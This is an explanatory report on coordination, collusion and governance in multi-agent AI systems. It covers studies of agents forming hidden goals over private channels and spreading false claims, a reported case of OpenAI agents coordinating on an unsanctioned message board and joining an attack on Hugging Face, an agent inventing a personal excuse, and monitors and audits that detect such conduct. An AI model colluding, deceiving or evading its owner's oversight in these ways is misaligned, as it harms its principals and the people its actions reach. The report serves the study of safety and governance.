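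Across the five models, a single agent scored on average about 24 points higher than the basic team. When the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to about 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for roughly 84% of the gap. The same adjustment reduced the safety lead's benefit by about three quarters. The document's benefit hardly changed, which suggests it worked in another way, probably by making coders more cautious within their own modules.

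The 84% is an uncertain estimate of cause and effect. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed whether agents tested and fixed things, so something else could have influenced both those behaviours and the score. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

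In the recommender task, the same adjustment accounted for only about 16% of the gap, and that result was statistically uncertain. Agents in the basic teams seldom noticed the misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the gap in the other task well, but at best explains only part of the gap in the recommender task. All the results come from Claude models doing jobs with impossible targets, and they may not apply to other models or to easier jobs.

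### Did the coders have interests of their own?

The sepsis teams' low scores resemble moral hazard in that the manager couldn't watch everything the coders did and the coders left useful work undone, but the experiment gave the coders no separate reward for finishing early, staying within their modules or missing a case. The worker in the gold mine, by contrast, avoids digging because digging is tiring. All nine agents in the sepsis experiment ran on the same model and had the same job to finish, and the researchers deliberately left out adversarial roles and conflicting goals.

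The two targets conflicted, but both belonged to the same principal. A hospital that wants good care at low cost is still one principal when it can't have both. If one agent had represented the patients and another an insurance company, the agents would have had to bargain over the choice between the targets.

The safety lead's success also suggests that conflicting interests were not the cause. The researchers made the lead responsible for the whole program and let it change other agents' code, without offering a bonus or threatening a penalty. In most cases, the team then caught more patients with sepsis. If the coders had wanted the program to miss patients, giving one of them more power could have made it miss more.

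The models may still have had preferences, such as a learned tendency to stay within an assigned task. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this tendency is often sensible, since an agent that freely rewrites other people's work can also do harm. But it wouldn't give the coders an interest in the result that conflicted with the hospital's. The closest match in Hammond and colleagues' scheme is miscoordination.

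### Collusion inside a team

Some agents on a team could still have a goal that the others don't share. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to look for this, and defines collusion as coordination by at least two agents that steers a team away from its intended objective. Such collusion can turn a cooperative system into a mixed-motive one, even though it has only one owner.

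To describe how far an agent has moved away from the team's goal, the researchers use a weighted sum much like Hao and colleagues' formula for mixed motives. If Fₙ is the score the designer wants the team to maximise, F꜀ is the hidden goal of the colluding group, and w is the weight an agent gives to the hidden goal, the agent acts as if it were maximising

(1 − w)Fₙ + wF꜀

w describes how the models behave, and they don't calculate it themselves. An agent that hasn't been told to collude may still act as if its w were above 0.

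A low team score isn't enough to prove collusion, because the score also falls when two engineers misunderstand each other and start the same task. So Nakamura and colleagues also measured each agent's regret, meaning how much better it could have done by changing only its own choice. They defined a suspected group's coalition advantage as the average regret of the other agents minus the group's own average regret. This is high when the group takes the best tasks and leaves the others with bad ones, but usually not when the group is merely confused.

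In the test environments, agents divided up programming tasks, scheduled meetings, and moved patients and supplies between hospitals. In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel in addition to the team's public one, without telling them to collude or hinting that they should. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models tested, but if the channel made no difference, chance alone would produce a rise in about half of them.

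In an appendix, Nakamura and colleagues compared runs with and without the private channel more carefully. A model that graded the conversations for signs of collusion scored them about half a point higher on average, on a 0-to-5 scale, when the channel was present, but the pair's advantage did not reliably increase. The low end of the scale also includes mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one unprompted message, an agent says which task it will take and suggests avoiding duplicates.

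GPT-4.1 mini did gain a small but statistically significant advantage in a longer test of 50 runs. But the researchers had picked it because its earlier result was high, and they describe the finding as exploratory. They also couldn't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra way to communicate. The experiment shows that private channels can change how agents talk, but it is weak evidence that ordinary agents form hidden goals and act on them.

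The results were clearer when the researchers told two agents to maximise their own combined score. The pair's advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the collusion grade rose by at least a point in 15. But the goal no longer came from the models, because one developer had given some members of a team different payoffs from the rest.

Agents with a hidden goal also need the means to achieve it. In the hospital environment, groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually got what they wanted, while groups made up only of department agents often failed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that designers should watch such powerful agents more closely. They also tested two defences. In the first test, a monitor read the private messages and reported any coordination over tasks to the whole team, and the average coalition advantage fell from about 3.8 to 0.4. In the second, colluders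 spread false claims about when a colleague was free to meet. Other agents believed the claims in 8 of 40 cases, but in none once they could see a reliable record of the colleague's availability.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts, but their account leaves little doubt that agents with a single owner can cooperate closely toward a goal their owner doesn't want.

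### Three reasons for the same silence

Suppose an agent finds a serious fault in a product and doesn't report it. It may be acting for a seller, who would lose money if the buyer knew. It may have a goal of its own, or one it shares with a few other agents, that differs from its owner's. Or it may want exactly what its owner wants but assume that a colleague will deal with the fault. An observer who sees only the silence can't tell which explanation is right, and each calls for different tools:

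| Situation | Where the conflict lies | Tools that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed principals | Between the people or organisations the agents serve | Contracts, mediators, reputation, repeated dealings, warranties |
| Agents that depart from a shared principal's goal | Between the owner and some of its agents | Audits, independent checks, limits on access, better training, replacement of the agent |
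| Aligned agents that coordinate badly | Nowhere | Clear responsibilities, shared requirements, communication, tests of the whole system |

The main difference between a rival and a disloyal teammate is that a rival is entitled to pursue its own interests. A seller may want a high price, so the buyer has to offer the seller something or go elsewhere. A developer doesn't owe a coding agent a compromise between good code and whatever else the agent may want. The developer can also read the agent's messages, change its instructions or switch it off, and no other principal has a right to object. Agents that depart from a shared goal are therefore a problem for the team's owner, but the owner doesn't have to bargain with them as a buyer does with a seller.

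Methods that help aligned agents can also do harm when some agents have other goals. More communication may help aligned agents, as the group chat did with some of the sepsis teams, but it may also help agents collude. Letting a safety lead change everybody's code worked well when all the coders wanted a good program, but a lead with a hidden goal would be the most dangerous agent on the team. Nakamura and colleagues' advice to restrict and check powerful agents conflicts with Srinivasan and colleagues' advice to give one agent broad authority. A developer can partly reconcile the two by giving the lead that authority and having someone outside the team test the result.

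A developer who doesn't know why a team is failing can start by making one agent responsible for the missing task and giving it the information and permission it needs. If the failure stops, poor coordination is the most likely cause. If it continues, the agent may lack the ability, and trying an easier version of the task can help show whether that's the problem. A stronger sign of a hidden goal is an agent withholding a fact it clearly knows, or behaving worse when it thinks nobody is watching. These tests aren't conclusive, since an agent that wants to win trust might pass all of them.

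One system can have all three problems. If a company sends a team of agents to negotiate with a supplier, the supplier's agent has reason to hide its lowest price. Two of the company's agents might agree to accept a bad offer so that both can report a quick success. A third might notice that the offer leaves out delivery and say nothing because checking the terms was another agent's job. A contract with the supplier would address only the conflict between the two companies. The company would still need to audit its own agents and make sure one of them reads the whole offer.

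## Do protocols, test markets and governance documents keep the two apart?

A company's agent and a supplier's agent need a way to find each other and exchange messages before they can bargain. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) provides one. Its developers finalized the text of version 1.0 in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

### What A2A leaves to the agents' owners

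The foundation describes four things that A2A standardises. An agent card is a file containing an agent's identity, capabilities, address and login method. A task is a unit of work with its own identifier, status and history. Messages can contain text, files, links or structured data. An artifact is whatever a task produces.

Suppose a furniture shop's agent wants a price for 200 chairs. It reads the card of a manufacturer's agent and sends a message describing the chairs. This starts a task, whose progress the shop's agent can check, and the manufacturer's agent returns the quotation as an artifact. Neither agent has to reveal its plans or how its tools work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution. It suits companies that want to keep some information private, such as the lowest price the manufacturer would accept.

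But these four things don't determine whether the price is fair, who pays if the chairs arrive late, or who decides a dispute about their quality. The protocol allows extensions, so companies could add fields for such terms. They would still need something outside the protocol, such as a contract and a court, to enforce those terms.

One developer's team can use the same A2A cards, tasks and messages as agents with different owners, so reading only the messages might not be enough to tell whether two agents have the same owner. A2A is like email, which colleagues and competitors use in the same way.

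Qian and colleagues, who developed the MPAC protocol, instead call A2A "single-principal by design", because they think it assumes one orchestrator that hands out the work, receives the results and resolves anything unclear. This seems too strong. The shop can ask for a quotation without having any authority over the manufacturer. Opaque execution would also be an odd feature for a protocol meant only for one developer's team of agents, since the developer can usually inspect everything. But they have a point about the structure of a task. One agent requests it and another carries it out, which fits a customer and a contractor better than two people with equal rights to the same document.

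### How MPAC handles a disagreement

Qian and colleagues released MPAC in April 2026 for people in that position. They argue that coordination between independent principals differs from teamwork in three ways. First, nobody has authority over all the principals, so the protocol must provide a way to settle disagreements. Second, an outsider's agent may have other goals and a reason to misreport what happened, so agents can't assume, as teammates can, that the others mean well and follow the same policies. Third, each principal needs records it can check for itself, whereas a team's records all belong to one organisation. The second difference is less sharp than the paper suggests, since one owner's agents can also collude, but the other two are convincing.

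A program called the coordinator runs each MPAC session:

1. Every agent identifies itself when it joins. The coordinator tells it the rules and gives it a role. An agent can't appoint itself arbiter.
2. Before an agent changes anything, it announces what it wants to achieve, which files or other resources it will touch, and how high a priority the work has.
3. The coordinator compares the announcements. If two overlap, it sends out a report naming the agents involved and the type and severity of the conflict.
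4. Each agent accepts or disputes the report and can explain its position. If the agents can't agree, one of them can take the conflict to an arbiter, which may be a person or another agent.
5. If nobody settles the conflict before a time limit, the coordinator freezes the disputed resources and rejects new changes to them.
6. An agent that changes a file reports a digital fingerprint of the file before and after the change. If another agent has altered the file in the meantime, the first fingerprint is out of date and the coordinator rejects the change.

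In less formal sessions, the announcement in step 2 is only recommended. For work between organisations, Qian and colleagues advise a stricter version, in which agents also wait for the coordinator's permission before each change.

They tested the protocol on the problem of Alice and Bob, whose agents both had changes to make to the same files. A Claude agent played each side. Alice's agent proposed making its security repair first, and Bob's agreed. When Bob's agent then tried to save changes based on the old files, the coordinator rejected them, and the agent redid its work on the new version.

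In another test, agents for a father, a mother and a child planned a five-day trip. The father's agent requested camping on days two and three, and the mother's requested a boutique guesthouse on day two. They settled on the guesthouse for day two and camping for day three. This is closer to a real conflict of interest than Alice and Bob's problem because the agents' prompts gave them different preferences, but a family on holiday still has many interests in common.

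### Does MPAC save time, and would it work between rivals?

Qian and colleagues also measured how long three Claude agents took to review a change that affected three parts of a program. In one run, the agents worked one after another, passed questions through a human go-between and fixed any conflicts afterwards. In the other, they worked at the same time and used MPAC.

| | One after another | MPAC |
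|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.8 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Time agents spent deciding, added up | 63.1 seconds | 57.1 seconds |
| Time lost to waiting and rework, added up | 68.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |

MPAC made the work almost five times faster, while the agents spent about as long thinking as before. But Qian and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, and they say the result demonstrates that the saving exists but doesn't estimate its usual size. The slower arrangement was also easy to beat because its agents worked one after another. Even without any waiting or rework, they would have needed 63 seconds, so about 36 of the 104 seconds saved must have come from working at the same time, which a single owner could arrange without MPAC. Qian and colleagues didn't compare MPAC with a team built in AutoGen or a similar framework.

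The agents in this test had no reason to want different outcomes, so the result is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. Qian and colleagues did write 66 tests in which an agent tries to break the rules, for example by joining without identifying itself or by changing a frozen file. These tests show whether the software enforces the protocol, but not whether an agent could exploit the protocol while obeying it.

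An agent using MPAC could exaggerate the urgency of its work, since it writes its own announcement. It could also refuse every compromise until the coordinator froze the disputed files, which would suit a principal who wanted them left unchanged. This might well happen if two companies were drafting a contract and one preferred the old wording. A good arbiter would help, but the companies would first have to agree on one. MPAC also has no payment message among its 21 types, so agents that wanted to compensate each other for giving way, as in the contracts Tewolde and colleagues tested, would have to do it outside the protocol.

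The protocol also depends on an honest coordinator. In one demonstration, two users on different computers each gave tasks to an agent, and the coordinator ran on one user's side. Friends might accept this arrangement, but a company would probably object if its competitor ran the coordinator, which controls which changes are accepted. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet developed a rigorous defence against participants that lie or forge records. MPAC clearly distinguishes between one principal and several, but its tests mostly involve principals who cooperate.

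### Markets where the agents have different owners

Test markets separate the two kinds of system more clearly, because each agent must represent one side. Microsoft, which developed AutoGen, also created the Magentic Marketplace in 2025, where separate agents act for customers and businesses.

Anthropic notes that recent economic research on bargaining between AI agents has tended to use imaginary goods. In Anthropic's own market, run in December 2025, agents bought and sold employees' real belongings, and each employee started with a budget of $100. The 69 agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees later met to exchange the goods, including a snowboard whose buyer already owned the same model.

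The agents had no ready-made procedure for negotiating, but Anthropic chose the models, ran the exchange and handled the money, and it had promised participants that the deals would go through. The agents therefore didn't need to find out whether a stranger would deliver. The experiment is good evidence that agents with different principals can agree on prices, but much weaker evidence that they can manage without a trusted organiser.

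Anthropic also mixed models in some runs, and people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with the weaker Haiku agent. An Opus agent asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers bid the price up, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when they sold to other Opus agents, though the two averages may cover different mixes of goods.

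Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices. The instructions didn't help buyers either.

Participants had trouble telling how well their agents had done. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed run and a Haiku agent in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The owner of a bad coding team can test the program it wrote. But the buyer has no reason to tell someone who sold a ruby for $35 that a better agent could have got $65, so the seller may never find out.

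One agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing a human who trades online. The excuse did no harm because the agents were only arranging for somebody to spend a day with a dog, but in a sale, an invented detail could raise the price. MPAC aims to provide a complete record of the conversation, which would show who invented the detail, but the buyer would still have to discover that it was false.

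Most commercial negotiations of this kind still have people on one side. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, gives two examples. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, which currently use people. In freight, HappyRobot's agents negotiate prices with carriers, most of which also still use people. The researchers consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents. As of mid-2026, they had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents from several business functions through explicit protocols.

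### Rules for one organisation

The researchers, from Gradient Institute, had earlier written about teams in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). In that report they assume that a single organisation controls how every agent is set up and used, and they exclude open markets and adversarial situations. They expect most problems to come from unreliable models rather than from deception. One of their examples is a personnel agent that has to work with agents from the IT and finance departments when somebody joins the company.

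The 2025 report explains how to identify and analyse risks but doesn't recommend controls to reduce them. Its methods of analysis include simulations, attempts to provoke failures, and staged tests that gradually expose the system to more realistic conditions. These methods would be much harder to use across several organisations. A company can simulate its own personnel and finance agents together, but it would need a supplier's agreement to include the supplier's agent, whose model and instructions it has never seen.

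The 2025 report focuses on one organisation, but it lists mixed motives among its six main types of failure. Reid and colleagues explain that agents can produce a bad overall result when each pursues a sensible goal, even under common governance. This could easily happen in a company that rewarded a sales agent for every order and a warehouse agent for keeping costs down. The sales agent might promise deliveries that would raise the warehouse's costs. But the company could quickly change both goals, and neither agent's department could choose to deal with another company instead.

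### Rules for several organisations

The 2026 report covers three situations. Under what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, which they may write together or leave to someone else, such as the owner of an online marketplace. In an open environment, agents meet on the internet and no one has authority over all of them, so each organisation should distrust unknown agents and check whatever it can.

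Reid and colleagues assign a system to one of these groups by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. They treat the organisations' interests as a separate question, which avoids the mistake of assuming that different owners always have opposed interests. For example, banks that want the same result and look for fraud together can work under federated governance, and so can companies that want different results and bargain over supplies.

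The report also sets out who can use each control. With several organisations, some controls need an agreement and others need shared technology:

| Control | One organisation | Several organisations under shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clear messages | Gives all its agents the same message format | Must also agree on what words such as "deadline" mean |
| Tests of the whole system | Puts all the agents in one test environment | Need an agreement that requires everybody to take part |
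| A variety of models | Chooses a model for each agent | Can't see each other's models unless the rules require disclosure |
| Undoing a mistake | Restores an earlier version | Need the other side's cooperation, a cancellation period or a legal remedy |
| Limits on a shared resource | Sets a limit for each agent | Need quotas or prices that the shared system enforces |

When different companies' agents share a limited resource, good intentions are often not enough. If one company tells its agents to take less, the others' agents can take what those agents leave. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation in which language models shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

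Price-fixing is harder still, because the agents' owners profit from it. Collusion inside a team damages the owner's work, so the owner has good reason to look for it. But a shop whose pricing agent has learned not to undercut a competitor's agent earns more at its customers' expense, so it has little incentive to read its agent's messages and reasoning for signs of collusion. The same monitoring works less well between competitors than inside a team, though the technology is identical. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces require sellers to monitor their agents, and also watch for prices that move together across supposedly independent sellers.

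The groups are sometimes hard to tell apart. Reid and colleagues illustrate how agents exhaust a shared resource with a team of agents that use up their organisation's daily allowance for an online service. They present this as a problem of federated governance, but the team apparently belongs to one organisation, which could ration the allowance itself. They do say that an "organisation" can be any unit with its own authority, even a team within a business. That definition helps with large companies, whose departments may have budgets to defend, but it makes it harder to count the organisations involved.

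Gradient Institute's 2025 report lists mixed motives as a risk within one organisation, while its 2026 report lists them among the new risks that arise when agents cross organisational boundaries. The later list is selective, so the difference may not reflect a change of view. But a manager who read only the 2026 report might not think to check whether the company had given its own agents conflicting targets.

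A system can also move from one group to another without its owner changing anything. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may believe it has sole control of a customer-service system because it expects its customers to be human. If customers start sending their own agents, the company must deal with agents it doesn't control. A test with cooperative human customers might then fail to show how the system handles an agent that tries every possible excuse for a refund.

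### Who can stop somebody else's agent?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) announces proposals for the harder case, in which different actors develop and operate the agents. The proposals came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and cover five areas: identifying agents, testing how they behave with other systems, monitoring them, reporting incidents, and encouraging good behaviour through means such as liability and insurance.

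The proposals don't assume that one accountable organisation controls the whole system. Some would also help the owner of an agent team, who needs to know which agent did what and whether the agents collude. Liability and insurance matter mainly when harm crosses from one organisation to another. A company may want compensation if a supplier's agent misleads its buying agent, but it can't claim compensation from itself if its planning agent misleads its coding agent.

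Automated containment, which the memo proposes as part of monitoring, is probably the hardest of these measures to transfer from a team to agents with different owners. It is meant to respond to dangerous behaviour as fast as AI systems act. A team's owner can install a program that switches off any of its agents. When agents have several owners, somebody has to decide whose program may switch off whose agent, and who pays for its mistakes. Competitors would also have a reason to report false alarms.

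In *When AI Agents Meet*, its announcement of a follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks which actors are best placed to carry out the measures and how to divide the responsibility. A marketplace operator could require every seller to accept an emergency switch to enter. The open internet has no such operator, so containment would depend on the agents' owners, the companies that host them, or the law.
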